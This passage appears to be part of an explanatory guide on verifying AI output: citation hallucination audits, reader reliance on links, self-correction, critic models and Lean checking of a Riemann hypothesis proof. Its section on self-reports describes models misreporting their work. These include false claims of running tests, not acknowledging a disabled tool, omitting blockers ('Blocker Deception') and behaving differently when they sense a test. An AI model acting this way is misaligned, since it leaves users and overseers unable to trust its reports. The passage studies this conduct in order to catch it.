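*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested whether cited web addresses worked. Across ten models and agents, between 5% and 18% failed. Between 3% and 13% also had no copy in the Wayback Machine, an archive of the web, which suggests that the model invented them. The rate of apparently invented addresses was 10.7% for research agents and 4.8% for ordinary models with search, but Google's agent accounts for the difference, since the rate for OpenAI's agent was only 3.5%.

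Dead links are fairly easy to fix. When GPT-5.1 could use a tool to test links before answering, the share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6%. The tool could not classify about a fifth of the links, often because websites block automated visits, but most of those probably worked.

Models are much better at citing a working, relevant page than at citing one that supports the statement. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models write research reports and used another model to compare each cited statement with its source. For each of the 11 frontier models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of pages were on the right topic. But the rate at which pages supported the statements ranged from 39% for GPT-5 Mini to 77% for Claude Opus 4.5.

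The method probably understates support, because the judge compared each statement with one source at a time. The claim that Brazil has 48% of the continent's people would fail when checked against either page alone, although the two pages together support it. The program also applied a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, though the citation may not have been meant to cover them all.

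For the *CiteTrace* dataset in *Verified Misguidance*, Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026) put 11,200 questions from Stack Exchange forums to ten models with web search. A small OpenAI model then compared 761,495 citing sentences with the pages they cited, and it agreed well with human judges on a sample of 200. The team counted 30.6% of citations as failures, with rates from 12.3% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 44.9% for GPT-5 mini. This count includes claims that were missing from the page or that the model took out of context, but not claims that the page contradicted (1.1%) or that the model overstated (7.1%). The cited page plainly supported the claim for only 61.2% of citations.

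Hirsch and colleagues measured recall in three open-source research agents on 20 tasks and found 58.7% for Nvidia's AI-Q, 28.5% for MS-Agent and 7.1% for TrajectoryKit. The two lower scores reflect different problems. MS-Agent's reports sometimes cited the agent's own notes instead of web pages, so many of its statements may have been accurate. TrajectoryKit, which runs on a small model, often attached an invented statistic to a real source.

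Most agents that summarised one page at a time made mistakes in 0.9% to 14.9% of the sentences that the team sampled. AI-Q, which summarised several pages at once, made mistakes in 62.0%. The team then tried giving AI-Q's orchestrator extracts from the original pages instead of notes, and telling it not to use information without a citation. Each change raised recall from 64.5% to about 70% on 50 tasks. The standard errors were 3 to 4 percentage points, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

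Scores from different audits are not directly comparable, partly because the audits define their measures differently. For example, the judge in *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) accepts a citation if the source supports some key points of the statement, which is a looser test than Liu and colleagues' definition of precision. The audits also predate GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2.

### Medical and legal answers

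Seo and colleagues also scored whether each source was a suitable type for its subject. In medicine, law and finance, 38.3% of citations were to unsuitable types, such as personal blogs, compared with 21.1% in other subjects. Part of this gap arises because the team's scoring table passed every type of source for shopping, everyday life and social questions. Without those subjects, the rate outside medicine, law and finance would be about 31%.

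The type of source is weak evidence of whether a particular page is right, but it can matter a great deal in practice. All ten models reached the same conclusion about vitamin A in fish oil, but their citations differed in ways a reader could not have seen from the answers alone. Anthropic's models cited the US National Institutes of Health, while Perplexity's and Google's cited marketing blogs, and 80% to 100% of those citations failed the support test.

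Dead links were also common in health answers. Rao and colleagues found that 17.4% of the links Claude Sonnet 4.5 cited on healthcare and medicine did not work, compared with 4.0% in mathematics. The health rates were lower for GPT-5.1 (7.1%) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (5.3%). Seo and colleagues cite earlier research in which up to 90% of medical answers lacked full support from their sources. That figure includes any answer with at least one unsupported statement.

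These audits provide less detail about law. Rao and colleagues mention *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), in which a court sanctioned a New York lawyer for filing a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. Looking up the cases would have exposed that error. A real case that does not support the argument is harder to catch, because someone has to read it.

### Whether longer reasoning improves citations

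A model that reasons longer usually also searches more, so their effects are hard to separate. In *BrowseComp-Plus* (2025), OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b answered 13.4% of questions correctly at low effort and 34.6% at high effort, but it also found far more of the relevant documents at high effort.

More searching can make citations worse. Onweller and colleagues varied the maximum number of tool calls and measured how often the cited pages supported the statements.

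| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

The researchers suggest that the models had too much information to keep track of. Another possible reason is that reports based on more pages contain more statements that combine several sources, which their one-source test would mark as unsupported. The figures for two calls probably rest on few citations, because the models had done little searching.

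In *Higher Reasoning Effort Improves Reference Verifiability and Changes Reasoning Summaries in GPT-5.5*, Mobini, Algaba and Ginis (2026) tested the model without search. They asked it for 20 references related to each of 1,000 scientific papers, once at low effort and once at high effort. The share of references they could match to real publications rose from 78.3% to 84.8%, a gain of 6.5 percentage points (95% interval 5.8 to 7.3). This is good evidence that extra reasoning reduces invented references when a model works from memory. They did not test whether the publications supported any particular claim.

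The researchers also scored the reasoning summaries for signs of care, such as doubts about whether a reference existed or checks of its authors and title. High-effort summaries contained more of these signs, but at a given effort level, summaries with more signs did not consistently come with more real references. A user therefore has little reason to trust one list over another because its summary mentions checking.

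Seo and colleagues compared reasoning and ordinary models that came from the same company and used the same search service. At xAI, the reasoning model's citations failed slightly more often than the ordinary model's (42.6% compared with 40.5%). At Perplexity, the failure rate fell from 34.1% to 18.0% with the reasoning model, which also gave fewer citations per answer. Calculated from the published averages, failed citations fell from about 3.9 to 1.2 per answer and passing citations from about 7.5 to 5.6, so some of the improvement may come from leaving out doubtful citations. The two Perplexity models could also have read different pages or differed in other ways.

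Results are also mixed for questions about videos, where the model already has the evidence. In *Multimodal Fact-Level Attribution for Verifiable Reasoning* (2026), raising reasoning effort from minimal to high lowered Gemini 3 Flash's score for linking statements to evidence from 69.7 to 64.4, but raising it from low to high improved Gemini 3 Pro's score by 6.1 points.

Training a model to find right answers does not seem to improve its citations. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, gave a 7-billion-parameter model and three search agents trained from it the same five passages per question. After each answer, they copied four words from it into a passage the model had not cited, then asked again. In one case, the model had correctly cited an article on Heath Ledger for the fact that he played the Joker. When they added "Heath Ledger plays the"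 to a summary of a Batman cartoon, the model cited that summary instead.

Between 9% and 15% of the original model's citations moved in this way on the three Wikipedia-based question sets. The rates for the three agents were mostly similar, and the study was large enough to detect a change of about 7 percentage points. These rates measure how easily matching words can attract a citation, not how often models cite pages they did not use.

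The evidence therefore does not show that longer reasoning makes citations more accurate when search is held constant. To test this directly, researchers could give the same model the same web pages at several levels of reasoning effort and have people judge whether the cited pages support each statement.

### What readers do with sources

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) asked 308 people eight difficult yes-or-no style questions, including the one about Brazil. Each person saw answers with and without an explanation, and with and without three links. Half the answers were wrong, but participants did not know this.

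| What readers saw | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Sources reduced agreement with wrong answers by 10 percentage points when the answer came with no explanation and by about 6 when it came with one. Unlike explanations, sources helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. But people still accepted most of the wrong answers. When there was no explanation, sources also made people more confident in their verdicts, even when the AI was wrong.

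Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a link, and 45 opened one on all four questions that had them. Overall, people opened a source about 26% of the time. When the AI was wrong, those who opened a source answered correctly only 37.0% of the time, though this was higher than the 24.2% for those who had links but did not open them. The people who opened sources may have been more careful anyway, so the links may not explain the whole difference.

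The rate of opening links depends on the setting. It was 63.8% in a smaller study by the same team, in which 16 people thought aloud while using ChatGPT. Both figures come from experiments, and people may click less often when nobody is studying them.

The links in the main experiment were also unusually good. All were real and relevant, and the pages were mostly accurate, so a careful reader could often use them to refute a wrong answer. Links to pages that repeat the AI's mistake could instead make a wrong answer more convincing.

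In Łajewska and Balog (2026), *Trust Me on This*, 21 crowd workers compared a better and a poorer answer to the same question and chose which they trusted more. They then saw the answers again with one of three additions: supporting passages, links from each statement to its source, or a note on what the answer left out. They preferred the better answer in 84 of 300 comparisons at first and in 165 with the additions.

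The additions made the choice fairly easy, since for two of the three types people saw an explicit message that the poorer answer had no traceable source. Yet in 45% of comparisons they did not prefer the better answer, often because the other seemed clearer or more practical. In their comments, participants valued sources for factual topics but tended to dismiss them for matters of opinion, such as the best Marvel film. These comments are only suggestive, and six of the 21 workers provided 180 of the 300 comparisons.

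### What a citation cannot show

A citation can support a false statement. If a page gives the wrong population for Brazil and the model copies the figure accurately, the citation still counts fully towards recall and precision. The reader has to judge the page or compare it with an independent one. Two pages that copied the same figure from a third do not provide independent support.

Citations also don't show which sources the model left out. *DeepTRACE* (2025) measures part of this with citation thoroughness, the number of accurate citations in an answer divided by the number it could have made from its sources. In its example, four of seven citations are accurate, but the sources could have supported ten, so thoroughness is 40%. In *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* (2026), models answered biomedical questions using five documents. In 81.8% of cases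 they cited only the first two, which suggests that the order of the documents influenced which ones they cited.

Both results concern sources that could have supported the answer, so leaving out a source that contradicts it does not lower any of these scores. A model could accurately cite one trial in which a drug worked, omit three in which it did not, and score 100% for recall, precision and thoroughness. To find the omitted trials, a reader would have to search for evidence against the answer.

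## Self-critique, critic models and machine-checked proofs

Reading a trace or opening a source takes time, so developers also have models and programs do some of the checking. A check's value depends on how independent it is of the model that wrote the answer. Suppose two checks each miss 20% of wrong answers. If their misses are unrelated, only 4% of wrong answers get past both. If they miss the same mistakes, the second check catches nothing new and 20% still get through.

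A model criticising its own draft is the least independent checker. A separate critic model is more independent, although it may have been trained on much the same text. A proof checker such as Lean applies fixed logical rules and does not rely on any model's judgement.

### Criticising a draft and revising it

Suppose a model's draft answer to the cafeteria problem leaves out the purchase and ends at 3. The model might then criticise its own draft for omitting the 6 new apples, and the revision would reach 9.

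The model may also repeat its mistake, because the same weights produce both the draft and the criticism. If it misread the question the first time, it will probably misread it again. The draft is also part of the text the model is continuing, which makes the model more likely to agree with it.

*Self-Correction Bench* (2025) separates these two causes. It planted identical errors in the model's own output or in text from someone else. Open models without reasoning training often corrected an error in someone else's text but continued past the same error in their own. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced this blind spot by 89.3%, so the models could often recognise the mistake but did not look for it. A model's natural mistakes may be harder to correct than planted ones, since it may lack the knowledge to recognise them even in someone else's text.

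*Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) found that the first step of a reasoning model's trace disproportionately influences the final answer, and that an error in that step can substantially worsen later reasoning.

One remedy is to combine backward and forward verification, as *BiVerify* (2026) does for mathematics. In the cafeteria problem, a backward check would start from the answer, 9, subtract the 6 apples bought and add back the 20 used, which gives the original 23. This would expose most arithmetic errors. But a model that forgot the purchase could start from its answer of 3, add 20 and also get 23, so the check would confirm the wrong answer.

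### Why self-correction failed in 2023

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, tested whether models could correct their reasoning without outside feedback. The models struggled, and their answers sometimes got worse. On grade-school word problems, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round of self-correction and to 89.0% after two.

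Some earlier studies reported gains because they used the correct answer to decide when the model should stop revising. This kept the model from changing right answers, but a user with a new question doesn't have the correct answer.

A little algebra shows why revision is risky for an accurate model. Let $p$ be the share of drafts that are right, $b$ the share of right drafts that revision spoils and $c$ the share of wrong drafts that it repairs. Accuracy after revision is

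$$p' = p(1-b) + (1-p)c,$$

which is higher than $p$ only if $(1-p)c > pb$. At GPT-4's starting accuracy of 95.5%, there are about 21 right drafts for every wrong one. Even if the model repaired half of its wrong drafts, it would lose accuracy overall by spoiling more than about 2.4% of the right ones.

Finding the mistake seems to have been much of the difficulty. A paper cited in *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* is titled *LLMs Cannot Find Reasoning Errors, but Can Correct Them Given the Error Location*. A person who points to the faulty step may therefore get a much better revision than one who only asks the model to check again.

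### What reinforcement learning changed

In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained models to correct their own answers. Each model answered a problem twice. Training rewarded correct answers and gave a bonus when the second attempt improved on the first. Without such a bonus, a model can earn as much reward by giving its best answer first and leaving it unchanged as by learning to correct itself.

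Before this training, Gemini 1.5 Flash's accuracy on competition mathematics fell from 52.6% on the first attempt to 41.4% on the second. After training, it rose from 60.0% to 64.4%. The model had learned to revise usefully, but revision added only 4.4 percentage points, while first attempts had improved by 7.4.

Reasoning models check their own work before they answer, and training that rewards correct final answers strengthens this habit. *Self-Correction Bench* suggests that such training fills a gap in ordinary training data, because people who write example answers rarely include a mistake followed by its correction. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also credits reinforcement learning for its models' ability to recognise their mistakes, but does not measure how much this ability improves accuracy.

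The 2023 result therefore doesn't describe current reasoning models well, but a model's check of its own work is still not independent. Self-checking can make a model's answers more accurate on average without helping a reader identify the ones that are still wrong, because the remaining mistakes are those the model failed to find or repair.

### Training a model to grade its own proofs

DeepSeek tried to make self-assessment more reliable in *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025). Proofs are hard to train on because a program cannot grade them by comparing a final number with the known answer. DeepSeek therefore trained a verifier model to list the faults in a proof and grade it 0, 0.5 or 1.

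A verifier can give a bad proof the right grade for the wrong reason, by reporting a fault that doesn't exist and missing the real one. To discourage this, DeepSeek added a meta-verifier, which judges whether the reported faults exist and justify the grade, and after this change the nonexistent faults largely disappeared from the verifier's reports.

DeepSeek then trained another model, the generator, to write a proof and grade it. For correctly formatted output, the reward is

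$$R = 0.76\,s + 0.24\,m\,(1 - |s' - s|),$$

where $s$ is the verifier's grade, $s'$ is the generator's own grade and $m$, between 0 and 1, is the meta-verifier's score for the generator's assessment. Suppose the verifier gives a flawed proof 0. If the generator admits the flaw and describes it properly, it earns 0.24. If it calls the proof perfect, it earns nothing. A correct proof that the generator recognises as correct earns 1, so the most profitable response to a fault is to repair it before finishing.

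As the generator improved, its proofs became harder to grade. DeepSeek responded by using more computation for verification. The verifier examined each proof many times, and further runs checked whether the faults it reported were real. This produced grades for training without human labels. The finished system scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a difficult mathematics competition for undergraduates, using many candidate proofs and repeated checks per problem.

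DeepSeek's system shows that training can improve how well a model assesses its own work. But the generator is trained to match the verifier's grades, which may be wrong. If the verifier misses a gap in a proof, the generator is fully rewarded for calling the proof correct. A user who sees a self-awarded grade of 1 is still relying on the verifier, even if the verifier wasn't used for that answer.

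### Separate critics and planted bugs

A separate critic model can review finished work that it did not produce. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family that OpenAI trained to point out problems in code.

To create training examples, people inserted subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and described each bug as if they had found it in review. The critic then wrote several criticisms of the same code, and people compared them. Because they knew where one bug was, they could tell whether each criticism described it. OpenAI trained a reward model on these comparisons and used it to train the critic by reinforcement learning.

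On code with natural errors, reviewers preferred the critic models' comments to those of contractors OpenAI had paid to review code in 63% of cases. This preference might partly reflect a more thorough style, but the critics also caught more bugs than the contractors. They also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that people had rated "flawless", although most of those tasks did not involve code.

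The critics also reported bugs that did not exist. People working with a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic did alone but reported fewer nonexistent ones, so their main contribution was to filter out false alarms. The critic helped them find more bugs than they would have found on their own.

False alarms matter even when a critic is fairly good. Suppose 20 of 100 pieces of code contain a bug, and a critic flags 16 of the faulty pieces and 20 of the 80 sound ones. More than half of its 36 warnings are then false. Of the 64 pieces it does not flag, 4 still contain a bug, so the risk of a bug in an unflagged piece is about 6%, down from 20% before the check.

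The wording of those 36 warnings affects how much work they create. A programmer can easily test "This function fails when the list is empty" by running the function on an empty list, but checking "The error handling may be inadequate" could require reading the whole file. A specific objection can make a hard answer easier to check if the reader can check the objection itself.

OpenAI's method also let people choose how thorough the critic should be. A search procedure generated several criticisms and scored each with the reward model, adding an adjustable bonus for raising more points. A larger bonus produced longer criticisms that caught more bugs but also included more invented problems. Even with the extra test-time computation, people still had to decide how many false alarms a reviewer could tolerate.

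### Working with a critic beyond code

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied similar help with checking factual claims in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025). People judged whether AI outputs were factually accurate, with or without an AI assistant. The assistant improved their accuracy, but people relied on it too much when they saw its explanation, confidence and verdict, and trusted it more appropriately when they saw only its search results and evidence.

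This suggests that a critic should show readers evidence before giving a verdict, because they can compare a quoted passage with the claim but have little to examine in a verdict alone.

Jain and colleagues also found that combining human and AI ratings, using the AI's confidence to choose between them, beat relying on either alone. A company reviewing thousands of outputs could use this method to decide which ones to send to people. It is less useful to someone who has to decide whether to believe the critic about a single answer.

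Choosing a critic from another company may reduce shared mistakes, but it does not guarantee that the two models' errors are independent. Both models may have learned the same false claim from the web or may misread an ambiguous question in the same way.

### What Lean checks

In mathematics, a program can check all of a proof's logic, replacing the critic's judgement. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes Lean, introduced in 2013, as a tool that reduces mathematicians' need to check their work repeatedly by hand.

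A person or model writes a theorem and its proof in Lean's formal language. Lean expands the proof into elementary steps, and a comparatively small program called the kernel checks each one against fixed rules, rejecting any that merely look plausible. The kernel is designed for soundness, in the sense used earlier for checkability. This makes it less convenient, because it also rejects a proof whose only fault is a gap that any mathematician could fill.

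As with the factorisation of 8,051, it does not matter how the model found the proof. But the kernel verifies only the formal theorem, so any English explanation the model also supplies may still contain mistakes.

A person must also check that the formal theorem means what they intended. Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, so 3 − 5 equals 0 there, and a statement copied from a textbook may change its meaning. An impossible assumption is worse, because anything can be proved from it. If a theorem assumes that a prime number is divisible by 4, one can validly prove that the number equals 7.

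A formal statement that is too strong is less dangerous than one that is too weak. If a mistake makes the statement false, nobody should be able to prove it, and the failure may reveal the mistake. But a proof will succeed if the mistake makes the statement trivial, and it will look like a significant result.

### Checking the Riemann hypothesis

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had made with Claude. The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, $\zeta(s)$, which is closely connected with the distribution of prime numbers. The formal statement is short:

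$$\zeta(s) = 0,\quad s \notin \{-2, -4, -6, \ldots\},\quad s \neq 1 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \operatorname{Re}(s) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

for every complex number $s$. The negative even numbers are exceptions because mathematicians already knew that the function is zero there. At $s = 1$ it has no finite value, but Lean has to assign it one, so the statement sets that point aside as well.

*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, reports that Lean's users confirmed a 17-million-line proof of the hypothesis in about a day. At ten seconds a line, one person working full-time would need more than 23 years to read the proof. Mathlib is Lean's shared library of mathematics.

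| What could have been wrong | How people ruled it out |
|---|---|
| The formal statement might not express the Riemann hypothesis | Experts in Lean and number theory had carefully vetted the version in Mathlib |
| The code might not compile | Dozens of people compiled it and obtained the same raw proof file |
| The code might prove some other statement | Two independent tools matched its theorem to Mathlib's statement |
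| Lean might have accepted an invalid proof | Several checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the raw file |

People who had no part in the proof wrote the statement. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes how the statement was added to Mathlib, in a project that also proved Dirichlet's theorem on primes in arithmetic progressions. The proof of Dirichlet's theorem is some evidence that the underlying definitions behave as mathematicians expect. If Claude had written both the statement and its proof, readers would have needed to examine the statement with more suspicion.

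The proof's other theorems needed that kind of attention. They extend the result to Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of the zeta function, and the release supplied its own statements of them. No proof checker can decide whether the twenty or so lines that state all the results express what mathematicians mean. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* goes through those lines and tests what happens without each condition. Two of the statements about L-functions need a strict inequality, because without it they would also cover genuine zeros on the line where the real part of $s$ is 0, and would be false.

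Sutherland (2026) logs the checks in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. All 175,187 modules compiled without errors. The main theorems rested only on Lean's three standard axioms, which rules out cheating by adding the desired result, or something equivalent, as a new assumption. Sutherland also confirmed that the Mathlib files matched the official ones byte for byte, so nobody had altered their definitions. One independent checker took less than 28 minutes to check the whole proof.

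Sutherland ran these checks with Claude Code, which is built on the same family of models that had produced the proof. Relying on Claude's account of what happened would have been a serious weakness, but other people repeated the work with their own computers and checkers. They ran the checkers on a copy of the proof that contained no code that could interfere with them. Two of the checkers have been formally proved never to accept a false proof, assuming that standard set theory is sound.

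A 76,000-line version followed on November 25. Michael Rubinstein, an outside mathematician, confirmed both versions by computer in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). At ten seconds a line, the shorter version would take about five weeks to read. Its shorter length makes it much more useful to someone who wants to understand the argument, but did not make the theorem more certain. The Lean and Mathlib communities had already certified the result and were looking forward to explanations of its new ideas.

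Few answers can be checked with a formal proof. Nobody can formalise a patient's illness well enough to prove a diagnosis in Lean, for example. Even when a company can formalise a property of a program, such as that it never reads outside its allotted memory, somebody must still decide whether that property is the right one to check.

### Can a model's report of its own checks be trusted?

Nobody had to take Claude's word that the Riemann proof was valid. More often, the user receives only a statement such as "I ran the tests and they all pass," which could be accurate, mistaken or a description of tests that were never run.

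OpenAI tests for such false reports. One evaluation in the GPT-6 Astra system card gives models programming tasks and records misleading claims in their final messages, including false claims to have completed an action or verified a result. Another gives a model a task that normally needs a web search, disables the search tool and records whether the model acknowledges that the tool isn't working. At maximum reasoning effort, the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol misrepresented its programming work four times as often as Astra. It failed to acknowledge the disabled search tool ten times as often.

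These ratios show considerable progress between the two models, but they do not measure how often users will encounter the problem. OpenAI chose the programming tasks to provoke dishonesty and left out the standard instructions that its products use to discourage dishonesty. Astra may also have behaved better because it treated the tasks as a possible test. In a separate simulation of coding work at OpenAI, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for Sol.

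In that simulation, a monitor flagged minor misbehaviour in 13.62% of Astra's tasks and 19.46% of Sol's. OpenAI gives overstated confidence and exaggerated claims of success as examples of low-severity problems, but the figures also cover other kinds of misbehaviour, so the monitor flagged minor false reports in at most these shares of tasks.

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that the next models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. In two tests, however, they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) calls this "Blocker Deception". The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, argues that similar scores mean the company is losing ground, because he expects tests to become more misleading and the challenge to grow as models improve.

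An omission of this kind is hard to notice. Suppose a user asks an agent to check a budget against last year's accounts, but the accounts file is missing. The agent instead compares the budget with figures from an old presentation and reports that the totals are consistent. Every sentence in the report may be true, but the agent never did the check the user asked for, and reading the report more carefully would not reveal this.

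OpenAI found that adding instructions to Codex, its programming agent, substantially reduced these omissions. Users of other tools can ask a model to list what it could not open, run or confirm. This may prompt a useful admission, but the list is still the model's own account. A mention of checking is weak evidence, as Mobini and colleagues found with reasoning summaries.

Records that the model did not write are better evidence than its own account. If an agent says a program passed its tests, the user can look at the testing software's output or run the tests again. Reading the tests also helps when the agent wrote them, since a test that checks nothing will always pass.

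## Whether more reasoning gives better-calibrated confidence

A model's stated confidence is a self-report, like its account of its own checks, but researchers can test it by comparing the confidence stated across many answers with how often those answers were right. If the confidence is informative, a reader who has time to check only three answers out of ten can choose the three in which the model was least confident. More reasoning could make the stated confidence more accurate by turning up reasons for doubt, or less accurate if the model mostly adds arguments for an answer it has already chosen.

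### Three measures of confidence

A model is calibrated if, for example, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. The most common measure of this is the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort the answers into groups with similar confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. For $n$ answers in groups $B_1, \ldots, B_M$,

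$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\big|.$$

The Brier score compares each confidence $c_i$ with the outcome $z_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\mathrm{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(c_i - z_i)^2.$$

Lower is better for the first two measures. The third, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

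Suppose three models answer the same ten questions and get the same six right. Model A gives 90% confidence to five answers, four of them right, and 70% to the other five, two of them right. Its confidence exceeds its accuracy by 10 percentage points in the first group and 30 in the second, so its ECE is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.20. Its Brier score is (4 × 0.1² + 1 × 0.9² + 2 × 0.3² + 3 × 0.7²) / 10 = 0.25. Model B gives every answer 60% confidence. Model C gives each right answer 95% and each wrong one 85%.

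| Model | ECE | Brier score | AUROC | Mistakes found by checking the four least confident answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.71 | 2.4 on average |
| B | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.50 | 1.6 on average |
| C | 0.37 | 0.29 | 1.00 | 4 |

Model B is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help a reader choose what to check. Model C has the worst ECE and Brier score, yet a reader who starts with its least confident answers finds every mistake. AUROC is therefore the most relevant measure for deciding which answers to check first. Calibration matters more to someone with a single answer, who might reasonably take Model C's 85% to mean the answer is probably right.

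### Reasoning models compared with ordinary ones

*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared six reasoning models with ordinary models built on the same base models, all with about 32 billion parameters. The models answered six sets of questions and chose one of ten confidence levels, from "almost no chance" to "almost certain". In 33 of the 36 comparisons, the reasoning model did better on all three measures. The table shows three pairs on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions.

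| Ordinary model and its reasoning counterpart | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Instruct, R1-Distill-Qwen | 0.129, 0.042 | 0.769, 0.782 |
| GLM-4, GLM-Z1 | 0.084, 0.029 | 0.675, 0.777 |
| EXAONE-3.5, EXAONE-Deep | 0.130, 0.104 | 0.749, 0.763 |

Higher accuracy does not explain all of this. On another set of factual questions, GLM-Z1 was 7 percentage points less accurate than GLM-4 but still had a lower ECE and a higher AUROC.

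In two of these three pairs, the reasoning model improved on the ordinary model much more in calibration than in telling right answers from wrong ones. On the non-mathematical questions in SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level problems, R1-Distill-Qwen's AUROC was 0.537, compared with 0.522 for the ordinary model, so either model's confidence would have been little help to a reader deciding which answers to check.

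There may also be fewer than 33 separate comparisons, because the published tables give identical figures for two of the reasoning models, QwQ and Qwen3 with thinking switched on. This is probably a copying error. It casts doubt on the cleanest comparison, which is between Qwen3 with and without long reasoning.

To find out whether the reasoning itself caused the improvement, Yoon and colleagues cut each chain off at 10% intervals, starting from 0%, and asked the model for an answer and a confidence level each time. Reasoning models' calibration improved steadily as they were given more of the chain, while ordinary models' calibration mostly showed no clear trend or got worse.

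Another model then edited R1-Distill-Qwen's chains, and R1-Distill-Qwen stated its confidence again. Removing the alternatives it had considered and the steps it had retraced left only the steps that supported the final answer. This raised its ECE on TriviaQA from 0.042 to 0.161, about the same as with no chain at all (0.150). Removing the part where it explicitly assessed its own confidence raised ECE only to 0.063. The result suggests that a model's confidence is more accurate when it has considered reasons why it might be wrong.

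Removing phrases such as "I think" and "maybe" worsened calibration, raising ECE to 0.109, but improved AUROC from 0.782 to 0.837. The model then gave almost every answer a confidence of either 95% or 65%. These two levels overstated its accuracy but separated right answers from wrong ones better than its original, more varied levels did.

Ordinary models also improved when the team showed them three examples of this kind of reasoning. GLM-4's ECE fell from 0.150 to 0.029 and its AUROC rose from 0.631 to 0.796. But forcing reasoning models to continue by adding "Wait" did not reliably improve their calibration further.

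### When longer reasoning makes a model overconfident

Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, found that four reasoning models often stated more than 85% confidence even when they were wrong. To test the effect of longer reasoning, they ran o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet at low, medium and high effort. According to the abstract, reasoning models "become even more overconfident with deeper reasoning", but accuracy and calibration improved when averaged over all the questions.

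The effect depended on the questions. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, going from low to high effort raised accuracy by 10.8% and lowered ECE by 5.5%. On SimpleQA, which asks for obscure facts, accuracy rose only slightly and ECE rose considerably more. On StrategyQA, where the models were already fairly accurate, neither changed much.

On questions that a model answered wrongly at every effort level, ECE rose by 7 percentage points for o3-mini and 2 for Claude between low and high effort. Accuracy on these questions is zero by definition, so ECE equals average confidence. The selection also leaves out every question that longer reasoning corrected, so the figures don't measure the overall effect of reasoning longer. They do describe the mistakes that remain, which are the ones a reader needs to catch. Mei and colleagues did not report AUROC. If confidence in right answers rose just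 as much, the order in which to check the answers would stay the same.

They also gave a trace to a fresh copy of the model and asked for a new confidence level. For o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, this improved calibration, especially when the prompt asked the model to look for flaws. Claude 3.7 Sonnet became more overconfident, and the share of its answers with 90% to 95% confidence nearly doubled.

Lacombe and colleagues' study of climate statements, described earlier, also found that longer reasoning raised overconfidence. As they increased Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning limit from 0 to 384 tokens, its overestimate of the scientists' confidence grew from 6% to 21.3%. On a similar task about which substances cause cancer, the overestimate grew from 15.6% to 35.6% by 320 tokens.

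The experiment is only indirect evidence about calibration in the usual sense, because the model was predicting how confident experts were in a statement, not how likely its own answer was to be right. A model that wrongly chose "high confidence" for a statement might have been very unsure of that choice.

Longer reasoning also had an uneven effect on accuracy. On the climate statements, accuracy rose from 41.7% to 45.0% with a small reasoning budget, fell to 35.7% at 768 tokens, and returned to 41.7% at the maximum of 24,576. With 300 statements, each figure has a margin of error of about 6 points, so the early rise could be due to chance. The later recovery makes it hard to argue that every increase in reasoning lowers accuracy.

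### How task, length and information affect the result

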